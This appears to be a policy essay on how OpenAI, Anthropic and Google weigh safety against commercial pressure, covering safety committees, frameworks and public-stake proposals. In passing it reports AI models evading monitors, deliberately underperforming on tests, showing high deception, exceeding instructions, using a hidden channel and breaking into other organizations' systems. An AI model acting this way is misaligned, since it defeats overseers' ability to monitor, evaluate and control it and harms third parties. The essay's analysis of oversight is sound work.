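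But OpenAI also admitted in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor and less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When researchers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded, and it could deliberately do badly on a test without detection. This weakens the good news a little, because a model that can hide what it is doing might also look safer in tests than it is. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

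Customers would soon notice if a model attacked other companies' systems, but not if its reasoning became harder to monitor. OpenAI fixed the attacks but released Astra with reasoning that was harder to monitor. A purely commercial lab might have done the same, though it might not have published the weakness. OpenAI may also have been right that Astra's better behavior and broader monitoring outweighed that weakness.

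Later that month, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back. The Wall Street Journal broke the news before OpenAI confirmed it, so the decision doesn't look like a publicity stunt.

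OpenAI's decision to withhold the model is the clearest case of either lab holding back a product it had planned to sell. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to do so, because customers don't want a deceptive model that ignores its instructions. The delay may have been short, since the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis was testing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November.

OpenAI's published accounts of the August pause, the restart and the September release do not mention the Safety and Security Committee. The committee may have approved every step, but the public evidence doesn't show that it did.

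### OpenAI's changing rules

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is safe to release. It promised to review the framework at least once a year, but by September 2026 it had not updated it since April 2025. The framework also contains no safeguards for models with Critical abilities. OpenAI had planned to write them before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it first. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI was improvising when it should have been following rules written in advance.

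According to Axios, OpenAI replies that most of the framework dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, and that it is rewriting the document. OpenAI had foreseen that Astra would need some safeguards, though nobody could have foreseen all of them. A company that writes its rules when a valuable model is nearly ready will find it harder to make them strict.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and European rules. Not For Private Gain considers it a weaker version of the first. The older framework calls for outside testing and covers models used only by OpenAI's staff. The newer one allows OpenAI to seek outside input but doesn't require it, and mostly covers models released to customers. The most serious known failure, the July break-in, involved models that OpenAI was testing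 internally, a situation the newer document largely leaves out.

OpenAI's new framework doesn't prove mission drift, because the old one is still in force. California can penalize OpenAI for breaking the new framework, so the company has a legal reason to promise less there than it plans to do. Outsiders would have reason to worry if OpenAI started treating the new, weaker framework as sufficient.

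OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which watched for catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The OECD dates this after the Hugging Face break-in, while *OpenAI Report Card* dates it just before. Spreading safety work around a company can bring it closer to the people who build the models. But under the multitask model, groups that also have products to launch may neglect safety work because it is harder to measure.

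The agreement with the attorneys general requires OpenAI to report publicly on its progress toward its mission at least once a year. OpenAI had not published a report by September 2026, and none seems to have appeared by early December, more than a year after the restructuring. The report would be a natural place to explain when and why the committee delayed models.

OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a share listing in June 2026, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026), but later decided not to list that year. Waiting postpones the pressure to meet quarterly profit forecasts, which Caskey and Ozel linked to workplace injuries. The decision is weak evidence about OpenAI's commitment to safety, because its models had just attacked another business, which gave it ordinary commercial reasons to wait.

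### Anthropic's dropped promise and the Pentagon

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Its leaders argued that no one would benefit if Anthropic stopped while less careful rivals carried on. In the new policy, Anthropic instead promised regular public reports on risk, and separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

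The argument about rivals is serious, and it predates the revision. A 2024 version of the policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a reckless rival had made Anthropic's own contribution to the risk small. But competition was easy to foresee in 2023, when the company won praise for the stricter promise. The revision also removed a commitment that could have become very expensive. Anthropic's policy called for consulting its Long-Term Benefit Trust about such changes, but the trustees' advice is not public.

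In the same week, Anthropic accepted a loss to keep another commitment. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. The company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk. On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk, which also threatened its sales to military contractors. Anthropic sued, and the early results were mixed.

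OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours and said it included similar limits. Not For Private Gain has asked whether OpenAI's safety committee reviewed that contract, and there is no public answer.

Anthropic's refusal lost it business and made an enemy of the government, but it also helped Claude rise to the top of Apple's app chart that weekend. The case is good evidence that Anthropic will lose a powerful customer rather than give up certain limits on how people use its models, though holding back a model that nearly every customer wants would be a different kind of sacrifice.

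### Anthropic's six-week delay

When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, Anthropic argued that the safeguards described in a 186-page report made a pause on its own most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests, after staff accidentally left them connected to the internet. Axios called the contrast between the two companies "a bit of a script flip" because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious one in public.

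On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

Nobody has published the cost, but it can be roughly estimated. If the next model would raise Anthropic's sales by a fifth, a six-week delay would cost the company about $1.6 billion in sales at its third-quarter rate. That is close to the $2 billion cost of the hypothetical delay in the first section.

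The direct benefit may be small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued, and the delay didn't apply to its rivals. If the $1.6 billion guess is right, Anthropic is paying about $500 million to $800 million for each day of postponement.

That calculation leaves out what Anthropic's staff may learn about security and alignment during those six weeks, which could easily be worth more than the extra days. Amodei may also hope that other labs will follow. If none does, the delay will support Fried and Reiter's argument that one cautious lab can't achieve much alone.

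Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading, so it already had the money from the offering. It may have found the delay easier to accept because it no longer had to impress buyers of its shares. Or its leaders may have become more worried between August and November.

The sequence also shows that the wording of a policy can be a poor guide to what a lab will do. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training, but in November it delayed its training. An observer who had compared only the two versions of the policy would have thought a delay was less likely after the change.

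### Google, which has no mission guardian

Google builds advanced AI inside an ordinary for-profit company, without a controlling nonprofit or trust. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, published by the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) compares Google with OpenAI and Anthropic to see whether their structures affect what they do. She concludes that all three follow the market, "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest."

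Her explanation is that AI requires so much capital that every lab has to please investors. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. This pressure is real and fits the models' prediction that safety becomes harder to protect as the rewards for commercial work grow.

The claim that companies resolve "any" tension in favor of money is too strong. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic accepted the loss of Pentagon business and later delayed its next model. Each decision seems to have involved some sacrifice, even if it also had a commercial benefit.

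Lévesque could still be right that structure made little difference, because ordinary companies sometimes make such sacrifices too. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew a military AI contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, a promise it dropped in 2025. Google had no guardian, yet it made a costly commitment and later abandoned it, much as Anthropic did with its promise to stop training.

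Google's founders hold a majority of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, so Google's leaders are fairly well protected from outside shareholders, as Anthropic's are. If a cautious decision needs only a founder who is willing to lose some money, Google, OpenAI or Anthropic could make one. The guardians at OpenAI and Anthropic would then matter mostly when the founders were not willing.

A guardian can be credited only with decisions that managers would have made differently without one. Kolter's two formal requests are the best candidates. Managers seem to have made most of the other cautious decisions in the table themselves. They may have been more careful because they expected the committee or the trustees to object, but they also had to think about regulators, lawsuits and employees who might resign. Evidence from three companies over a few years isn't enough to separate these influences.

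### The decisions that nobody announces

The table can't show how often each lab chooses caution, because companies decide which conflicts the public hears about. Suppose a lab faces 20 binding conflicts in a year. It chooses the safer option in five and announces them all. It chooses money in the other 15, and only one of those decisions leaks. The public would see the lab choose safety in five cases out of six, although it did so in only one out of four.

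Leaks and disasters make labs look less careful than they are. Outsiders know a great deal about the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in because it led to investigations, but much less about tests that staff stopped in time. A lab that caught ten dangerous models early might never mention most of them, especially if the details would help attackers or rivals.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that outside assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. They may find problems that OpenAI's own staff missed or played down. But they would also need to see the records of a release decision to learn whether a manager saw the test results before approving it, or how much money a delay would have cost.

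## Proposed changes to labs and public funds, tested against the evidence

OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general requires at least two directors of the OpenAI Foundation to have no seat on the board of the company the foundation controls. Two directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, meet that condition. Two months before Christiano joined, OpenAI put two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, on both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*).

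The Not For Private Gain coalition wants more separation, including a Foundation chief executive who is independent of the company. The Foundation had no chief executive in September 2026. The history of the Danish savings banks supports the coalition's case, since their foundations' directors largely supervised themselves and most of the banks disappeared. But two directors who don't sit on the company's board can only ask awkward questions, because the others can outvote them. To replace that board over its members' objections, the Foundation would need a majority of directors who don't sit on it.

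Complete separation between a foundation's board and its company's could go too far. Hansmann and Thomsen's results suggest that a few shared directors may keep a foundation informed about its company. Independence also didn't save the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, since they had almost no support inside the company.

### Staff, lawyers and records for the safety committee

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls it unrealistic for part-time directors to oversee a company with thousands of employees. It asks for full-time staff and outside experts for the Safety and Security Committee. Twenty specialists at $1 million a year each would cost about half of what the OpenAI Foundation gave away in 2025, so the Foundation could afford them.

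The best evidence for such staff comes from the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. In June 2026 OpenAI employees linked suspicious activity to the company's cybersecurity tests but advised that the tests didn't need to be stopped. A committee employee who read incident reports could have told Kolter the same day, which would have given him the chance to stop the tests. Nobody knows whether he would have done so.

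The International Finance Corporation's complaints office shows the risk of relying on staff alone. It had professional investigators for years but still couldn't make the corporation pay for the harm they found. OpenAI's committee, by contrast, can halt a release but may not learn that it should, so staff would help it more than they helped the complaints office.

Under the agreement with the attorneys general, OpenAI's company must supply the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs. The contract isn't public, so outsiders can't tell who would hire the committee's staff or set their pay. If the company did both, an employee who hoped for a better job there would have a reason to avoid challenging it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports paying flat salaries without shares, but that could make recruitment difficult because the best candidates can earn far more at a lab.

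Not For Private Gain also asks whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers. The safety-first rule covers only safety and security decisions, and the directors need advice on which decisions those are. The company's lawyers represent a client that would often benefit from a narrow reading of the rule. None of the studies of foundations or agencies tested whether separate lawyers help, so the case for them rests on common sense.

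The coalition's third request is for records. It has asked OpenAI to disclose when the committee delayed a model or required extra precautions, and how OpenAI told the committee about security incidents. It also wants the attorneys general to demand documents that the committee wrote at the time of each important decision. Having to write down its reasons before a release would make it harder for the committee to invent better ones after an accident.

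Norway's experience supports publishing a record of the committee's reviews. Because Norway's ethics council published its recommendations, anyone could see how often the central bank chose a milder measure. A similar record at OpenAI might list each model the committee reviewed, the length of any delay and whether managers objected. OpenAI could wait six months to publish it and leave out details that would help an attacker. The committee might respond by making its requests informally, so the record should include delays that began with a request for more data.

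### A safety committee required by law

These changes would affect one company, but Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose amending corporate law so that every AI startup must have a safety committee on its board. They compare OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, and argue that legislation should address the problems that led these companies to invent unusual structures full of conflicts.

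A law would partly answer the objection that one cautious lab only loses business to its rivals. Kolter's two formal requests for delays suggest that a board-level committee can slow a release. But his committee belongs to a nonprofit and must ignore investors' financial interests, protections that a committee of an ordinary startup's board would lack. According to Fan and Nguyen, venture capital firms usually take board seats in the startups they finance, so the people checking a model's safety could include some who need it to sell.

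The law would therefore have to specify who may serve on the committees, what members must consider and whether they can stop a release. It would also need to cover Google, which is not a startup. Without those terms, the law could produce committees that meet four times a year and approve everything.

*First, Do No Harm* (2026), a plan from the US Senate campaign Abdul for Senate, goes much further. Every leading lab would have to become a public benefit corporation, and the public would appoint or elect just over half of its directors. The plan cites as a precedent the Federal Reserve, which has directors who represent the public.

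Such a majority could outvote the investors' directors on a $10 billion release. It would also bring in the pressures that public officials face, so public directors might resist investors well but have trouble resisting a president. The California pension board that kept its tobacco ban shows that these pressures can protect a public goal. The Minerals Management Service, which faced demands from Congress for more drilling, shows that they can also undermine one.

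### Selling part of the foundation's stake

Suppose a foundation owns $160 billion of shares in a single AI company, and its directors must decide whether to support a safety measure that would cut the share price by 10 percent. The table compares its loss with those of foundations that had already sold some shares and bought other assets, and of a trust that owns nothing. It assumes that the sales didn't lower the price and that the other assets keep their value.

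| Mission guardian | Shares in the company | Other assets | Loss | Loss as a share of its wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation that sold nothing | $160 billion | None | $16 billion | 10% |
| Foundation that sold half | $80 billion | $80 billion | $8 billion | 5% |
| Foundation that sold 90% | $16 billion | $144 billion | $1.6 billion | 1% |
| Trust that owns nothing | None | None | None | None |

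Selling half the shares cuts the loss from $16 billion to $8 billion, but $8 billion would still pay for more than five years of grants at the OpenAI Foundation's recent rate of about $1 billion in new commitments over eight months. A director might well hesitate to lose that much. Diversification therefore weakens the conflict but doesn't remove it, unless the foundation sells nearly everything.

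The other assets might fall too. If bad news about one lab also hurt chipmakers and cloud companies in the foundation's new portfolio, and that portfolio lost 1 percent, the foundation that sold half would lose $8.8 billion.

Underwriters Laboratories is the best precedent for a sale, because its nonprofit parent sold shares without giving up control. The Wellcome Trust is the precedent to avoid, at least for a body whose purpose is to control a company, because it lost control of its drug company by selling its shares. Bracy's suggestion that the OpenAI Foundation rely on a special class of share would prevent that loss of control.

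Selling shares would leave the Foundation with less to lose from a falling share price, but it would make OpenAI's directors easier to remove. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months and the Foundation names the replacements. If each share carries one vote, a Foundation with 26 percent can block such a vote unless about 90 percent of the other shares support it. With 13 percent, that threshold would fall to about 77 percent.

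Selling $80 billion of shares would also take years. Anthropic's record public offering raised about that much, and OpenAI's shares don't yet trade on an exchange. A foundation that planned to sell next spring would have a new reason to want a high share price until then. It could reduce that temptation by setting a schedule for the sales in advance and having someone else carry them out.

Faster giving would help for the same reason. Not For Private Gain points out that the Foundation's planned spending of $1 billion in a year was less than 1 percent of its stake, while American law requires private foundations to spend about 5 percent. Five percent of $160 billion would be $8 billion a year, and the Foundation would probably have to sell shares to pay for it.

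The Foundation's warrant is a harder problem, because it pays out only if OpenAI's share price grows by an average of almost 17 percent a year for 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed. The Foundation would still have that reason if it sold all its ordinary shares. Exchanging the warrant for a fixed sum would remove it.

A guardian with nothing at stake may delay a decision unnecessarily, because it loses nothing by waiting. Fried and Reiter would count that as a danger. For decisions about catastrophic risk, it seems a smaller danger than having a guardian with a stake in the outcome, since a delay can end in two months.

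None of these proposals changes what employees own. If staff and technology partners who hold equity cause drift, as the *Harvard Law Review*'s *Artificial Intelligence* argues, reform has to cover them too. A modest start would be to give the people who estimate risks cash instead of equity, because a safety-first rule with a threshold puts most of the commercial pressure on them.

### Enforcement from outside

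Lévesque concludes in her report for the AI Now Institute that labs give in to market pressure whatever their structure. If she is right, rearranging their boards will achieve little unless someone outside the lab can enforce the mission. State attorneys general are the obvious candidates. *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Benesch, describes them as the leading enforcers against AI companies, mostly under existing consumer protection, civil rights and privacy laws.

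State prosecutors can secure large penalties. In August 2026, prosecutors from 47 states, Washington, D.C., and several territories announced a settlement with Meta over claims that it had knowingly designed addictive products that harmed children. Meta will pay between $12 billion and $17.1 billion and change its products for young users, according to Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement* (2026). Amba Kak, AI Now's co-executive director, called this the least Meta could do and said that fines after the harm are not enough.

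Her objection is much stronger for catastrophes. Suppose a release carries a 0.5 percent risk of disaster, and the company expects a $17.1 billion penalty if the disaster happens. The expected penalty is about $86 million, so a purely commercial company wouldn't accept a delay that costs $2 billion to avoid it. The penalty would have to reach $400 billion to change that decision, and many companies couldn't pay that much.

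Attorneys general would do better to enforce duties that a lab can break before anyone gets hurt. California's attorney general could ask whether OpenAI told the safety committee about the agents' hidden channel, or whether the committee had the staff promised in the agreement. Senior OpenAI executives must already be available to meet the attorney general's office at least quarterly, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. Not For Private Gain urges the attorneys general not to rely only on what OpenAI tells them at those meetings.

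The Hershey case suggests that an attorney general can overrule even a controlling owner and is most likely to act on behalf of local voters. An agency with technical staff and no duty to attract jobs would be a more reliable enforcer, though the history of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shows that an agency with a single mission can also be lenient with its industry.

### Letting investors remove the guardians

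Fried and Reiter are more worried about guardians whom nobody can dismiss. They think Anthropic is much less likely to have a fight like the one at Ben & Jerry's, mainly because a supermajority of its stockholders can use a "kill switch" to end the Long-Term Benefit Trust and remove the directors it elected.

But guardians can also do too little, as critics say the directors of Denmark's savings-bank foundations did, and a kill switch would not have helped in that case.

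Critics such as AI Lab Watch fear that an override leaves the Trust powerless. Investors would use it when a halt was expensive, whether or not the model was dangerous. They can see the lost revenue but usually not the test results, so a pension fund could hardly tell whether a guardian was right to halt a $10 billion release.

OpenAI's limit on removals is one compromise. Its shareholders would need about two years to remove the whole board, which is long enough for most disputes about a release to end. Another compromise would be a six-month delay before a vote to remove guardians takes effect. The guardians could keep a halt in place while testers finished their work, and investors could still remove guardians who were pursuing a private cause. A determined company might use the delay to find a way around the guardians, as Unilever did, so it would work only if nobody could release the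 model without the guardians' consent.

### The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

Public funds raise the same conflict on a larger scale. In June 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would take half of the shares of every company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI models, data centers, chips or advanced robots. The companies would issue new shares, halving existing owners' stakes. A national fund would hold the new shares, and a seven-member commission would vote them.

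According to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* summary, the fund would be worth about $7 trillion. It would pay out 5 percent of its value a year, or $350 billion, enough to give each American a little over $1,000. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, presents the bill as a way to "slow it down" as well as to share the money.

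The commission must promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill lists the goals in that order but doesn't give earlier ones priority, so the commission has to balance all five. Jensen would expect managers to excuse a failure on any goal by pointing to the other four.

Some of the wording does favor safety. The financial goal is solvency, which is much less demanding than maximizing returns. The commission would put representatives on company boards, and they could advance the five goals even at shareholders' expense without risking a lawsuit. Commissioners couldn't own shares in AI companies or work for one within five years of leaving. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

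But the protection from lawsuits would cover a representative who voted against a delay because it threatened jobs, as well as one who voted for the delay. At OpenAI this could even weaken the present safety-first rule, because a representative of the fund would apparently be free to consider workers and solvency too.

The payout creates more direct pressure. If an industry-wide safety decision lowered share prices by 10 percent for a year, the payout would fall from $350 billion to $315 billion, and each American could receive about $100 less. The bill averages the fund's value over only twelve months, so people would notice quickly. With a five-year average, the same fall would cost each person about $20 in the first year.

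The source of the cash is also unclear. The bill doesn't require the fund to sell shares to pay for distributions, and most of its assets would be shares. To raise $350 billion from dividends on half of the shares, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because the other shareholders would get the same amount. Anthropic had an operating loss in the first nine months of 2026 and could not afford its part. The commission could sell shares and lose votes, press companies for more profit, or let Congress spend less than the full 5 percent, but only the last option would preserve its reasons to favor safety.

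Several technical clauses would have surprising effects on the labs' existing guardians:

- The fund would receive half of every class of share. Read literally, that includes the special shares through which the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Trust choose directors. Each guardian might then need the commission's agreement to elect anyone.
- An AI company could no longer share a director with an organization that isn't an AI company. This would apparently end the overlap between OpenAI's two boards within 90 days, which goes further than Not For Private Gain has asked.
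- The commission couldn't vote its shares in competing companies in a way that coordinates how they compete. The clause is meant to prevent a cartel, but it might also stop the commission from making OpenAI and Anthropic delay similar models together.

The ban on coordination seems the most serious flaw. A joint delay would answer the objection that cautious labs lose ground to reckless ones, and a shareholder that owned half of every American lab would be unusually well placed to arrange one. Christiano has written that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries. An exception for safety measures would fix the problem, but it would add to the worries of critics such as the American Action Forum, which published *An End to AI Competition*.

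The bill would require the commission to publish its votes every quarter, which is better than most pension funds do. The commission would also report annually on boardroom activity, but these reports cover commissioners who sit on company boards, and another clause bars commissioners from those boards. The commission might therefore have nothing to report about the representatives who do sit on them. This looks like a drafting mistake and would be easy to correct.

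Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats take control in January 2027, but Sanders would have to reintroduce the bill, and President Trump could veto it.

### A 5 percent stake, and a government that owns what it regulates

OpenAI has put forward a smaller version. A few weeks after Sanders introduced his bill, Altman proposed to the Trump administration that several AI companies give the government 5 percent of their shares, according to a Financial Times report described in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026).

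OpenAI hasn't explained whose shares it would hand over. If the Foundation owns 26 percent of the company, a stake worth $200 billion, then 5 percent of the company is worth about $38 billion. Issuing new shares would spread the cost among all the owners, and the Foundation would lose about $10 billion. If the shares came from the Foundation alone, it would lose all $38 billion, and OpenAI's other investors would lose nothing. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to rule out taking the shares from the Foundation alone.

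A 5 percent stake would give the government money but little control. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want protection from regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. That is a guess, but companies seldom give away billions of dollars without hoping for something in return.

A 5 percent stake would increase the federal government's direct financial interest in a lab's profits by only about a fifth, because the government already takes 21 percent of a company's taxable profits. If a safety rule cost a profitable lab $2 billion in profit, the government would lose $420 million in tax. Owning 5 percent of the lab would add about $79 million to that loss, while owning 50 percent would add $790 million, nearly tripling it.

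Politics could magnify the effect. Few voters know how much tax an AI company pays, but its share price changes every day, and a president can boast about it. A yearly check would make the connection even plainer. Norway's parliament suspended its fund's exclusions when they threatened a tenth of the portfolio, and Norway doesn't even regulate the American companies involved. A government that owned half of OpenAI and decided whether its models were safe would face a similar choice between returns and safety at every major release.

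Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of public stakes overlook their civic benefits. They have a point, because a public owner could demand information that a regulator never sees and vote against a reckless chief executive. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects to public stakes as the latest in a long series of calls for political control of new technology. But the record of the Minerals Management Service suggests that an owner who wants revenue may control the industry too little.

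Congress could put the shares in one agency and safety regulation in another. The Sanders bill partly does this by creating a separate commission, but the commission would sit inside the Treasury. The breakup of the Minerals Management Service suggests that separating them would help only to a limited extent, because both agencies would still answer to politicians who want the money.

It might work better to separate the public's financial stake from its control over releases. A tax on AI profits would give the public a share of the gains without giving it a reason to protect a share price, and a public body could hold a special share with a veto over dangerous releases and no right to dividends. Anthropic's Trust shows that control without a right to profits is legally possible, though the Trust lacks the veto this body would have. The government would still lose tax revenue when the veto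 was used, as it does whenever it regulates a profitable industry, but no household's check would depend directly on the release.

Klaassen (2026) reports in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* that the US government already owns stakes in 40 companies, and describes these stakes as bids for control without an exit strategy. A government that can't easily sell its shares has a lasting reason to protect their value, so any law that creates a stake in an AI company should specify when and how the government would give it up.
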